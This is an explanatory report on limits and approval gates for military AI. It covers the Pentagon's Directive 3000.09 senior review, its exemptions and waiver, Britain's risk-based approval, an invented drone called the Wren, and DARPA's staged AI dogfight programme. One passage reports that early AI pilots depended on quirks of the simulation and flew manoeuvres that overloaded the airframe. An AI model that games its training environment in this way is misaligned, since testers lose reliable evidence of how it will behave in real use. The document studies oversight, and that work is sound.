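# Capability caps on military AI: staged upgrades, approval gates and the difficulty of verifying compliance

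## What a capability cap is and how an approval gate works

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to identify targets, process surveillance footage and help commanders choose tactics. The Pentagon alone has more than 300 AI projects in development, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). A government that wants to limit such systems can cap their capabilities, restrict what soldiers may do with them, or allow upgrades in stages, with tests and an official's approval required before each one. Most limits in force today apply to a use, a function or a test result, and rarely to how capable the system is.

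### Caps, use restrictions, bans and export controls

A capability cap is a rule that a system may not exceed a stated level of performance or autonomy. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s similarly limited the tonnage of each battleship, regardless of how its owner meant to use it.

A use restriction limits what people may do with a machine without changing the machine itself. Until 2023, the Department of Defense let American commanders use supervised autonomous weapons without special approval to defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden attack, as long as the weapons did not select human beings as targets. Under this rule, the same gun could be used against an incoming rocket without special approval, but not against a person.

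A ban removes a whole class of weapon. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 outlawed the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). Human Rights Watch (2012) called for such a ban on fully autonomous weapons before armies acquired them.

An export control governs who may receive a system. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), foreign sales of autonomous weapons go through a separate technology-security process, and American forces may keep and use a model they would never sell.

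These differences affect verification, the gathering of evidence that a party is keeping to a rule. Inspectors usually have to measure the machine to verify a cap, whereas for a use restriction they need records of how the machine was used. They verify a ban by searching for banned machines and an export control by tracing shipments.

### The six elements of a gate

An approval gate is a point at which development, fielding or an upgrade must stop until a named authority agrees. Governments can use this procedure to enforce a cap, a use restriction or an ordinary safety standard. A staged upgrade has several gates in sequence. Engineers plan a series of versions, and each adds capability only after the previous one has passed its tests or been approved.

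A gate has six elements, which can be illustrated with an American memorandum on weapons that shoot down drones, although it is not specific to AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed it on 28 September 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* (UAS stands for unmanned aircraft systems). The terms below come from the original version. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported a corrected version on 10 November.

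1. The measurement. Somebody has to choose a quantity, such as a hit rate, a rate of false alarms or the number of minutes a system acts without an operator. In the counter-drone memo the quantity is the risk of using the weapon.

2. The threshold. This can be a number or a form of words. Hegseth's approvers may grant provisional permission when tests point to "low or manageable risk", a phrase that two careful officials could apply differently. The direction of the threshold matters too. Most gates set a floor: the system must be at least this safe or this reliable. A capability cap needs a ceiling, and a machine can clear any number of floors while it climbs past the level that a cap would forbid.

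3. The evidence. Approvers may ask for trial results, operating logs, design documents or a legal opinion. Under the memo they must make use of test results and approvals that another service or agency already holds. Much depends on who produced the evidence. An independent tester is a body that tests a system and does not answer to those who build or buy it. The Pentagon's operational test office does work of this sort, and this year's budget request would cut its funds by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

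4. The authority that decides. The memo gives every approval hurdle an owner, a deadline and a route for appeal to higher levels. If an official does not act within 30 days, the unit that made the request must notify the secretary's office.

5. The consequence of failure. A system that misses the threshold may have to stop, go back for repair or continue under conditions. Hegseth's approvers can still refuse, but they must sign an explanation and send it to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work. That puts extra paperwork on the official who says no, which tilts the gate towards yes. Where failure has no consequence at all, there is no gate. In 2021 the Pentagon circulated six tenets for responsible AI, and four of ten project officials later told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, that their projects' requirements were not aligned with them.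 The tenets obliged nobody to stop. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told KJZZ that the memo containing them is "not a department instruction".

6. The trigger for a new decision. A material change is an alteration large enough to require a new test or approval. According to the department's announcement, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reprints, the services will not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. So an official has to make two judgements, on the size of the change and on its danger.

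Software makes the sixth element especially difficult, because an update of a few lines can change which objects a system treats as targets. Such a change is harder to see than a new barrel on a gun. Engineers can repeat the earlier tests after each update (regression testing), but those tests may not exercise behaviour that the update introduced. Somebody also has to monitor the system in service, because conditions change even when the code does not. KJZZ reports that three of the ten officials in the GAO survey did not know whether their projects would have continuous monitoring after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300, some of them at an early stage, cannot give a rate for the whole Pentagon, but they suggest that the last element is easy to neglect.

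### Autonomy and capability are different scales

Writers on autonomous weapons have long disagreed about what the term means. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of an agreed meaning as a gap that the Pentagon's push for AI has exposed. In September 2026, a United Nations group of governmental experts came closer to a common wording, describing a lethal autonomous weapon as a system that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator.

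The most common way to classify weapons with autonomous functions is by the human's role. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) describe three arrangements. With a human "in the loop", the machine does part of a task and then waits for a person before continuing, so a person starts each attack. With a human "on the loop", the machine can carry out the attack alone while a person supervises and can intervene. With a human "out of the loop", nobody can intervene once the machine has started. They counted at least 30 countries that already had defensive weapons with a supervised mode, for attacks that arrive too fast for a person to respond.

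This scale does not measure how capable the machine is. A land mine ranks at the top for autonomy because it needs no human after somebody arms it, but its capability is low because its trigger can be a simple mechanical switch. A sophisticated image-recognition system that proposes targets to an officer, who approves each one, is highly capable but ranks low for autonomy. The scale also applies to each function separately, so one aircraft can navigate on its own but need a human command to fire its weapon.

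Research on civilian AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, also supports this. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes five degrees of user involvement for a single example agent handling a single request, with the capability of the underlying model held constant.

 

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) says that benchmark scores measure how well an agent performs, so testers must measure its autonomy separately, by how much user involvement it needs. Performance and autonomy are still related, and the same compendium describes a 2023 scheme by Morris and colleagues in which higher levels of autonomy become possible as capability grows. Designers can give a crude machine full autonomy, as the makers of mines did, but a machine needs considerable skill to select targets well on its own. A cap on performance therefore also limits competent autonomy, but performance can still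 improve under a cap on autonomy.

### A drone with a function switched off

The Wren, an invented example, is a small armed drone that flies its route by itself and uses a camera and software to recognise military vehicles. In service, an operator watches the video, selects a vehicle and orders the strike. The manufacturer also installed a software function that can select and attack a vehicle without an operator, but left it switched off. A technician can turn it on by changing one setting.

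The Wren's operating level is the performance and autonomy at which it runs in service, with a human in the loop. Its latent capability is what it could do after a change of settings, software or parts, which includes operating without a human in the loop. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) makes a similar division for AI agents in organisations, rating what an agent is inherently able to do separately from the autonomy its owners allow it. Real weapons have the same gap. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, humans stay involved in today's systems often because of hardware limits but "sometimes just as a software choice".

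Suppose first that a rule caps the operating level, so that a person must select every target. The Wren drone complies when it leaves the factory. To confirm that it still complies in use, an inspector needs each drone's settings at take-off and a log that matches every weapon release to an operator's command. One visit proves little, because a crew could change the setting before a mission and restore it afterwards. The inspector also has to rely on logs supplied by the party under inspection.

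Now suppose that the rule caps latent capability, so that no drone may be able to pick the right vehicle, unaided, in more than 50 of 100 trials. Service logs cannot show whether a drone complies, because the function never runs in service. The inspector has to obtain the software, switch the function on at a test range and count the successes. If the Wren succeeds in 85 trials, it has been in breach since it left the factory, though nobody has ever used the function in combat. A low score would not be enough to establish compliance, because a later update or a better camera might raise it. The inspector would also have to examine the drone's design to find out which changes it can accept. Logs mainly reveal a drone's missions, and a state might agree to disclose those but not the design, or the reverse.

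Drafters do not always make clear which level they mean. The Department of Defense exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from its top-level review only if the weapon has no mode in which it is "intended to function" autonomously, so the Wren's status would depend on intent. According to Newsmax's *Sen. Slotkin Introduces Bill Limiting Pentagon AI Use* (2026), a bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin would bar the Pentagon from deploying fully autonomous weapons capable of killing without human authorization. If the bill itself uses the word "capable", lawyers could argue that it covers a weapon whose autonomous function is switched off.

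### Reasons for staging and reasons against it

Safety and trust are the reasons military officials give most readily. Six of the ten officials in the GAO survey said their teams had identified risks in using their systems in an operational environment, KJZZ reports. A staged programme lets a team study such risks while a human still starts each attack. Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, can foresee AI that determines which targets to hit. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people must first have confidence that it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered".

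Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) makes the legal case that autonomous weapons would struggle to tell civilians from combatants, and that their opacity would make it hard to hold an operator or developer accountable. A legal review at each stage could catch some of these problems before anyone fields the weapon, but Human Rights Watch also wants a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates others. Its argument supports a fixed cap more readily than staged upgrades.

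Restraint between rivals is a different kind of reason, since it could justify limiting even a weapon that works perfectly. Fujimoto and Benz, of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, start from the economist Thomas Schelling's point that war is not a zero-sum game, so two adversaries can both gain by limiting the weapons that make a crisis unstable. They concede that it may be too early for arms control on AI, because countries are still working out what they want from the technology. In the meantime, they point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without agreed limits. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, by an American and a Chinese author, also addresses restraint between rivals. It discusses steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses, which would be use restrictions rather than caps.

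Opponents of slow approval argue that delay also causes casualties. In his memo, Hegseth tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone weapon, according to ExecutiveGov. A base that waits a month for permission is open to attack for that month. This argument is strong for a defensive weapon whose hazards testers already understand, but weaker for a new autonomous function, because approvers have no earlier results to rely on and nobody yet knows how the function fails.

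The other objection is that rivals will not wait. British defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets, and one told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop", according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). This is a stronger argument against a permanent cap on autonomy than against a gate, because an army can decide to field weapons that choose their own targets and still test them first, though the tests take time. Newsmax reports that Slotkin accepts that the United States must win an AI race with China and argues that winning requires limits on the Pentagon's use of AI. The disagreement is over how long a gate would delay deployment, how quickly a rival could exploit the delay, and how many dangerous failures the tests would catch.

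### Has any government capped military AI by measured capability?

A brief search of news reports and research papers on 4 December 2026 found no government that had capped military AI at a measured capability level. Such caps may still exist, because the search could have missed public rules and would not have found secret ones.

The most detailed American proposal of 2026 sets other kinds of limit. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would require human supervision of autonomous weapons, a way to stop them and records of how they select targets, according to the Arms Control Association. The bill would also forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Testers would have to confirm that systems work as anticipated against adversaries who adapt, which sets a minimum standard of performance. The committee also urged the Pentagon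 to "maximize uses" of the technology. Slotkin's bill would forbid a function outright, so a drone that chose targets would be prohibited however accurately it did so.

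## Sign-off before development and fielding: the American and British rules

The main American approval gate for autonomous weapons is an internal policy, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Usually called Directive 3000.09, it replaced a 2012 policy of the same name. In what the department calls the senior review, three senior officials must approve certain weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before troops receive them. Because the directive is not a law, the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, and President Trump ordered a rewrite in June 2026.

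### Which weapons count as autonomous

The U.S. Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further operator input. This includes operator-supervised weapons (those with a human "on the loop"). A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

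A semi-autonomous weapon may search for possible targets, identify and track them, choose when to fire and steer itself to impact, provided that the operator decides what to attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that these categories rest mainly on the operator's role. Tan points out that by this measure even the Israeli Harpy, a drone that could find and destroy enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s, was arguably autonomous.

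The phrase "specific target group" separates the two classes. A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a model of tank is not, so a drone sent to destroy any tank of a given model is an autonomous weapon. Tan raises a harder case, in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for the tanks one by one, it is uncertain whether the operator still selected the targets, and whether the commander would be responsible for an unlawful strike.

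The two main definitions also apply different tests. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select targets alone, but semi-autonomous if it is *intended* to attack only targets an operator has picked. The Wren, the invented drone with a switched-off targeting function, could arguably meet both. Some real weapons are in a similar position. According to Tan, Altius drones from the American arms company Anduril can carry out a whole mission while an operator supervises. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to decide whether to attack each target.

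Under the directive, a weapon with both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode needs the senior review unless an exemption covers it. Whether one covers the Wren depends on its intended use. The U.S. Department of Defense tells its acquisition chief to ensure that procurement rules require a written record of why a weapon is exempt, once before formal development and again before fielding. An auditor could later compare that record with how crews used the weapon. Commanders need approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions, so a crew that switched on the Wren's autonomous mode to hunt vehicles without approval would break the rules even if the original record was truthful.

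### Exemptions

The U.S. Department of Defense directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance or anything that is not a weapon system. The last exclusion could matter more as armed forces adopt software that recommends targets to commanders. Tan finds it unclear how the directive would treat AI agents that plan operations and propose courses of action.

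Four other categories must meet the directive's standards for testing and legal review but do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against attacks that are sudden or too numerous to handle one at a time
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations
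- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of electronic jamming, against equipment

As before 2023, neither of the defensive exemptions covers a weapon that selects people as targets.

The exemptions grew in other respects in 2023. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) exempted supervised weapons only when they protected crewed bases and platforms. The 2023 version added the defence of uncrewed craft and networked defence, in which the weapon may be some distance from the base it protects. The 2012 version also required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they would not choose new targets if they lost communications. The 2023 exemption omits that rule. A drone that chose new targets when jammed would probably still count as having an autonomous mode, but reviewers would have to infer this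 from the definitions.

### What the signatories must be shown

The senior review has two parts, one before development and one before fielding, and a weapon that the department both develops and fields must pass both. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer, sign each time. The official in charge of research is the third signer before development, and the official in charge of buying and maintaining weapons is the third before fielding.

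| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of judgment over the use of force | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its controls, doctrine and training allow this |
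| Limits on an attack | The design keeps attacks within the time, area and other limits that commanders intend, and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets | No separate condition |
| Failure and tampering | The design minimises the probability and consequences of failures | Safeguards are in place, and so is monitoring for changes in environment, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed performance under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
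| Operators | No separate condition | Training is adequate and trained operators can readily understand the controls |
| AI ethics | Plans exist to follow the department's ethical principles | Deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

None of these conditions sets a numerical threshold. The central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is deliberately flexible. According to a 2018 government paper cited by the Congressional Research Service, the right level can differ between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon. The department defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job, so designers need not reach the lowest possible risk by building a weapon that never fires.

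The U.S. Department of Defense could later add numerical requirements, since its research chief is responsible for overseeing work towards minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomous functions. Those thresholds would set minimum standards, so the officials who sign off on weapons would still have no cap on capability to enforce. They could approve a weapon that selects human targets if they found that it met the conditions and the law.

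A long stretch of work can take place before the first gate. Formal development of a major programme begins at Milestone B, the decision to start engineering a particular product, while for smaller programmes it begins after the preliminary design review. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, as opposed to tests, exercises or experiments. The Wren's makers could therefore build a prototype that hunts vehicles unaided, and fly it on a range, before any of the senior officials had to sign.

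A working group helps the signatories. Its members come from the offices for policy, acquisition, research, legal affairs, AI and operational testing, and from the Joint Staff, and the policy office appoints the chair. All must be federal employees or serving military personnel, so contractors cannot join. When one of the services asks, the group also advises on whether a weapon needs the senior review. The approvers are separate from the team that builds a weapon, but they belong to the department that wants to use it. The director of operational test and evaluation, who comes closest to being an independent tester, sends a representative to the working group but is not a signatory.

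### The waiver for urgent military need

Any of the four officials who sign at either stage can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The U.S. Department of Defense directive does not define urgency, set an expiry date for a waiver, or require the review to be held afterwards.

Under the U.S. Department of Defense policy of 2012, a waiver could remove every condition of the senior review except the legal one. The 2023 version of the waiver clause drops that exception. The practical effect is probably small, because a separate paragraph, which the waiver does not cover, still requires the services to carry out legal reviews of these weapons. The duty to test them also lies outside the waiver. A weapon granted a waiver would therefore skip the senior officials' judgement, including their check that those tests and legal reviews had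 taken place.

The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver it issues under the directive, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### When an approved weapon changes

The U.S. Department of Defense lists five kinds of change that can send an approved weapon back through both reviews: changes to its algorithms, missions, operating environments, or targets, or to the countermeasures an enemy may use. The change must be substantial enough to take the weapon outside its earlier approval. A conventional weapon that is made autonomous also needs the senior review, unless an exemption applies.

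Suppose the signatories had approved the Wren to choose its own targets among tanks in open desert. A plan to attack trucks as well, or to use the drone in cities, would probably need new approval. An update that helps it find the same tanks in the same desert more often is harder to classify, because the algorithm has changed but the directive does not specify how much change is substantial. Such updates would matter most for a capability cap, since the only difference is that the drone does its task better.

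The directive sets the approved weapon, rather than the previous version, as the baseline for judging modifications, so ten minor updates could together require a new review even if none would alone. This rule works only if somebody in the programme keeps comparing the current software with the approved version.

Testing after a change follows separate rules, which became less rigid in 2023. The U.S. Department of Defense's 2012 policy required regression testing of the software after any change, to confirm that critical safety features still worked. It also required testing of every new operating state, such as a new search mode. The 2023 version calls for the "best-available" methods and makes the director of operational test and evaluation responsible for directing the extra tests for new operating states. This flexibility may suit software that learns from data, because a fixed set of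 old tests can miss new behaviour. It also makes testing depend more on the director's office, which faces a deep budget cut.

### Has any weapon been through the review?

Public statements during the policy's first decade indicated that the senior review had never been used. In March 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense, a trade publication, that "to date, no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Before the 2023 update, Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw it, confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*.

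After the update, officials became less forthcoming. In October 2023 DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the department was staying quiet about reviews as it launched Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap drones within two years. In June 2026 DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as still "largely unforthcoming" about how it applied the directive or to which weapons.

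Successive editions of a congressional briefing have become less definite about whether the United States has lethal autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) stated that the country did not currently have them. The *Defense Primer* (2025) said it was "not known to" have them. The March 2026 edition omits that statement and reports that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing such weapons or has already developed them. These changes of wording are weak evidence that the weapons exist, but they show that outsiders can no longer rely on the answer from 2019.

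The empty record has three plausible explanations. The simplest is that no weapon required the review. The exemptions cover most existing guided and defensive weapons, experiments do not count as fielding, and a programme manager who wants to avoid the review can leave the choice of target to an operator. Horowitz's statement and the 2022 briefing both fit this explanation.

Breaking Defense notes that the deputy secretary may instead have waived the review for any weapon that met the criteria. The spokesperson's statement is consistent with this, because a weapon with a waiver has not been "required" to undergo review. Horowitz's answer makes a waiver less likely but does not rule it out. If he meant that no weapon had ever met the criteria, there was nothing to waive, but he may have meant only that nobody had completed a review.

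The third explanation, which has become more plausible since 2023, is that the department may have reviewed and approved weapons in secret. Tan reads the policy as meaning that the military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. Tan knows of no report to the contrary, but notes that the department has never stated this directly.

The first explanation has the most support for the years up to 2022. Public evidence cannot settle the matter for the years since, although some members of Congress may know the answer. According to the Congressional Research Service, a law requires the department to report to the congressional defence committees every year, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

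### Loopholes, or a process working as intended

Human Rights Watch (2023) argued that the 2023 update left the 2012 policy largely intact, including its "significant loopholes". Its main example is the waiver, which lets a few officials set aside the senior review when they judge the need to be urgent. The policy's text supports this objection. Urgent need is also most likely in wartime, when commanders want new weapons quickly and testers have had the least time with them.

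Defenders of the directive reply that critics misunderstand what it is meant to do. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued before the update that the policy requires a demanding review for a defined class of weapons, unless they are exempt, but neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. In Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*, Horowitz said that one aim of the update was to clarify the language so that people inside and outside the Pentagon would understand it the same way.

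The defenders are right about the text. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that "human judgment over the use of force" can mean that a person assesses the situation and decides to deploy a weapon, which then operates autonomously. But this does not settle Human Rights Watch's complaint. If the directive's value lies in its rigorous process, it matters whether officials can bypass that process and whether outsiders can find out. Recent requirements to report to Congress partly address this, but they do not inform the public.

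A Defense Department official added to the confusion in June 2026 by telling NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that, according to Directive 3000.09, the military has always kept an operator in the loop when it uses autonomous functions. The phrase "in the loop" does not occur in the 2023 text, and the senior review exists to consider weapons that would work without such an operator. The official may have described current practice correctly, but the department could end that practice by approving such a weapon, without changing the directive.

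### The rewrite due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, a wider order to speed up the adoption of AI. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former marine, objected to the pace. In a letter of 12 June, he asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether the department had done enough analysis of the risks to American troops. He also argued that if an American autonomous weapon killed civilians in a country that hosts American bases, the host government might restrict their use. An enemy could try to provoke such an accident by deceiving a weapon the Pentagon had fielded too hastily. Gallego (2026) asked whether the department had assessed this danger and what safeguards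 protected civilians in host countries. He wanted answers by 26 June, and about a week after sending the letter he told NOTUS that he had heard nothing.

Horowitz, who had by then left the Pentagon, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, and that the 2023 text was drafted to adapt to new technology. He still saw a role for Congress in writing into law that human decisions are central. But reliability is a separate issue from human control, and an army has less reason to reject a weapon that reliably hits targets no person has chosen than one that misses.

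As of 4 December 2026, three months after the deadline, news searches had found no report that the department had issued a revised directive. The revision may be late, or the department may have signed it without publishing it. The law would still require the secretary to notify the defence committees of an unpublished revision within 30 days and explain the changes. The 2023 version is therefore the latest public one.

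In June 2026 Bloomberg News reported that the Pentagon had approved a new targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The document is unclassified, but the public can read only an outdated edition from 2018. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried Bloomberg's report, a new chapter describes current practice as human in the loop, with a person initiating each action. It then describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them, and suggests that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The chapter also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide any.

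The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that its AI does "not autonomously select or strike targets". The Joint Staff attributed the new doctrine to a review lasting several years. The Pentagon's response is compatible with the doctrine, because it described the present and the chapter concerns the future. The doctrine also doesn't remove any approval gate. A weapon that initiated attacks under human monitoring would count as operator-supervised, and would still need the senior review under the 2023 text unless a defensive exemption applied. The doctrine does suggest that planners expect to bring such weapons forward.

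The department is also creating an organisation to field them. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new four-star headquarters for drones and robotics is due to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", and its planners intend to consult Congress about powers to buy equipment. The 2023 directive requires the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies to submit weapons for senior review. If the new command develops its own weapons, a revised directive would need to add it to that list. Otherwise, it could be disputed who must submit those weapons for review.

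The Arms Control Association reports that the defence bill drafted by the Senate Armed Services Committee in June would write the Pentagon's existing review process into law. The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could give approving officials evidence from systems in use as well as from tests. The full Senate had not taken up the bill when NOTUS described it later that month. If it passed in that form, the Pentagon could no longer abolish the senior review by reissuing its own policy, although officials would still decide what "appropriate" judgment means.

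### Britain's risk-based approval

Unlike the Pentagon, which sorts weapons by function, Britain sorts projects by risk. The Ministry of Defence set out its rules in November 2024 in Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. The rules apply across the ministry and the armed forces and cover AI in general, not only weapons. Projects assessed as riskier need approval from someone more senior. Each defence organisation also has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for how it applies the rules.

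The two countries would probably treat software that recommends targets to a commander differently. American officials might conclude that it is not a weapon system, in which case Directive 3000.09 would not apply. A British team would have to assess the software's risk and seek approval at the matching level. The British method can therefore cover dangerous systems that its drafters did not foresee. But the risk rating is a matter of judgement, and a team that underrates its own project may never need approval from the senior people who would have stopped it. The American criterion is narrower but easier to check, since an engineer can often establish whether a weapon can choose targets on its own.

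Under the British rules, greater capability could raise a project's risk rating, for example if a drone became able to find people in a crowd. It could also lower the rating, if better recognition meant fewer mistakes. Risk-based approval is therefore not a capability cap, and neither is the American senior review. If Britain dropped its requirement that humans always choose targets, as officials have considered, risk-based approval could continue. But approvers would no longer have a fixed rule for refusing weapons that select their own targets, and would have to weigh the risks of each one.

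## DARPA's air combat programme: autonomy raised in stages

Engineers settle much of what an autonomous weapon can do before the Pentagon's senior review applies to it. The clearest public example is Air Combat Evolution (ACE), which trained AI to fly a fighter jet in close-range dogfights. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military research, began the programme in 2019. By September 2023 the AI was flying a real F-16 against another F-16 flown by a human pilot. The AI had to meet safety and performance conditions before it could move to the next stage, but none of the published conditions set a level it must not exceed.

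### The plan of 2019

DARPA intended to train the AI much as the Air Force trains new fighter pilots, beginning with basic manoeuvres against one opponent. The programme's first manager, Lieutenant Colonel Dan Javorsek, said in DARPA's *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019) that the fights would become harder and more realistic only after human pilots were confident they could trust the AI in "bounded, transparent and predictable behaviors". Fighter instructors would monitor the AI's progress from inside the aircraft.

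DARPA then hired five teams of developers and planned three phases: computer simulation, small uncrewed aircraft, and full-size combat aircraft in 2023 (DARPA, 2020). The teams were also to advance from one-on-one fights to two-on-one and two-on-two.

Under the framework in DARPA's *ACE*, a human may plan the engagement, select the targets and choose the weapon, while the AI handles flying and tactics. This division of work was a design goal and did not restrict how the armed forces might later use the technology.

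DARPA needed a way to measure pilots' confidence in the AI because progress depended on it. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), test pilots flew in L-29 training jets at the University of Iowa while cockpit sensors recorded their physical responses. The readings gave researchers clues about whether a pilot trusted the AI to handle the dogfight while the pilot attended to the wider battle. But trust is a weak measure for an approval gate, because a pilot may trust an unreliable system and because ACE set out to increase trust as well as measure it.

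### Simulated dogfights, and a stage that DARPA skipped

The first stage, the AlphaDogfight Trials, ended in August 2020. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), a paper by one of the eight finalists, describes the format. AI pilots flew one-on-one against each other, against expert human pilots and against opponents that DARPA supplied, including one that behaved like a cruise missile. The winning AI pilot, from Heron Systems (which the defence firm Shield AI later bought), then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator, five fights to none.

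The score was easy to understand but was weak evidence of safety. According to The Washington Times (2024), the AI had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the early simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, and that the developers added one before any real flight. Part of the AI's advantage may have come from manoeuvres that a pilot in a real jet would avoid.

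In 2021 the developers added missiles to a simulated contest that had used only guns, and had the aircraft fight in teams. The War Zone's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA's Virtual Dogfights* reported Javorsek's warning that earlier AI had often failed outside the simulator because it had come to depend on quirks of the simulation. Flights with small aircraft, planned for late that year, could have exposed such failures with nobody on board.

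DARPA skipped the planned flights on smaller aircraft. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, a later manager of the programme, said in DARPA's 2023 announcement that an upgraded test jet had let the team go straight to full-size flight and save a year or more. This was reasonable engineering, since the jet supplied data from a real fighter and had strong protection for its crew. Even so, DARPA was not bound by a stage it had planned itself. The announcement describes the omission as a time saving and mentions no outside body that had to agree.

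Colonel James Valpiani, who led the Air Force Test Pilot School when the military announced the dogfights, told reporters that the AI moved to live flight only after simulations showed that it was routinely safe. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* reports that the company's AI had to kill its opponent in more than 90% of the matches it began on the attack, and die in fewer than 10% of those it began on the defensive. The company tested the software first in simulation, then connected to real aircraft hardware, and finally in supervised flight.

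Both percentages are minimum standards, not caps. They come from a contractor's promotional case study, which does not say whether DARPA, the Air Force or the company chose them.

### The X-62A and the fights against a human pilot

The full-size aircraft was the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. Calspan, which helps operate it, says the test software runs alongside the original flight computer. The jet also has a system of "safety trips", which dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the AI, steadies the jet and gives control to a safety pilot, who can also disconnect the AI at any time.

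AI first flew the jet in December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory counted 12 flights that month, shared between ACE and the laboratory's own programme on longer-range combat. ACE's AI manoeuvred against computer-generated opponents and used simulated weapons. Hefron reported no major problems, though the flights differed from the simulations in some ways, as he had expected.

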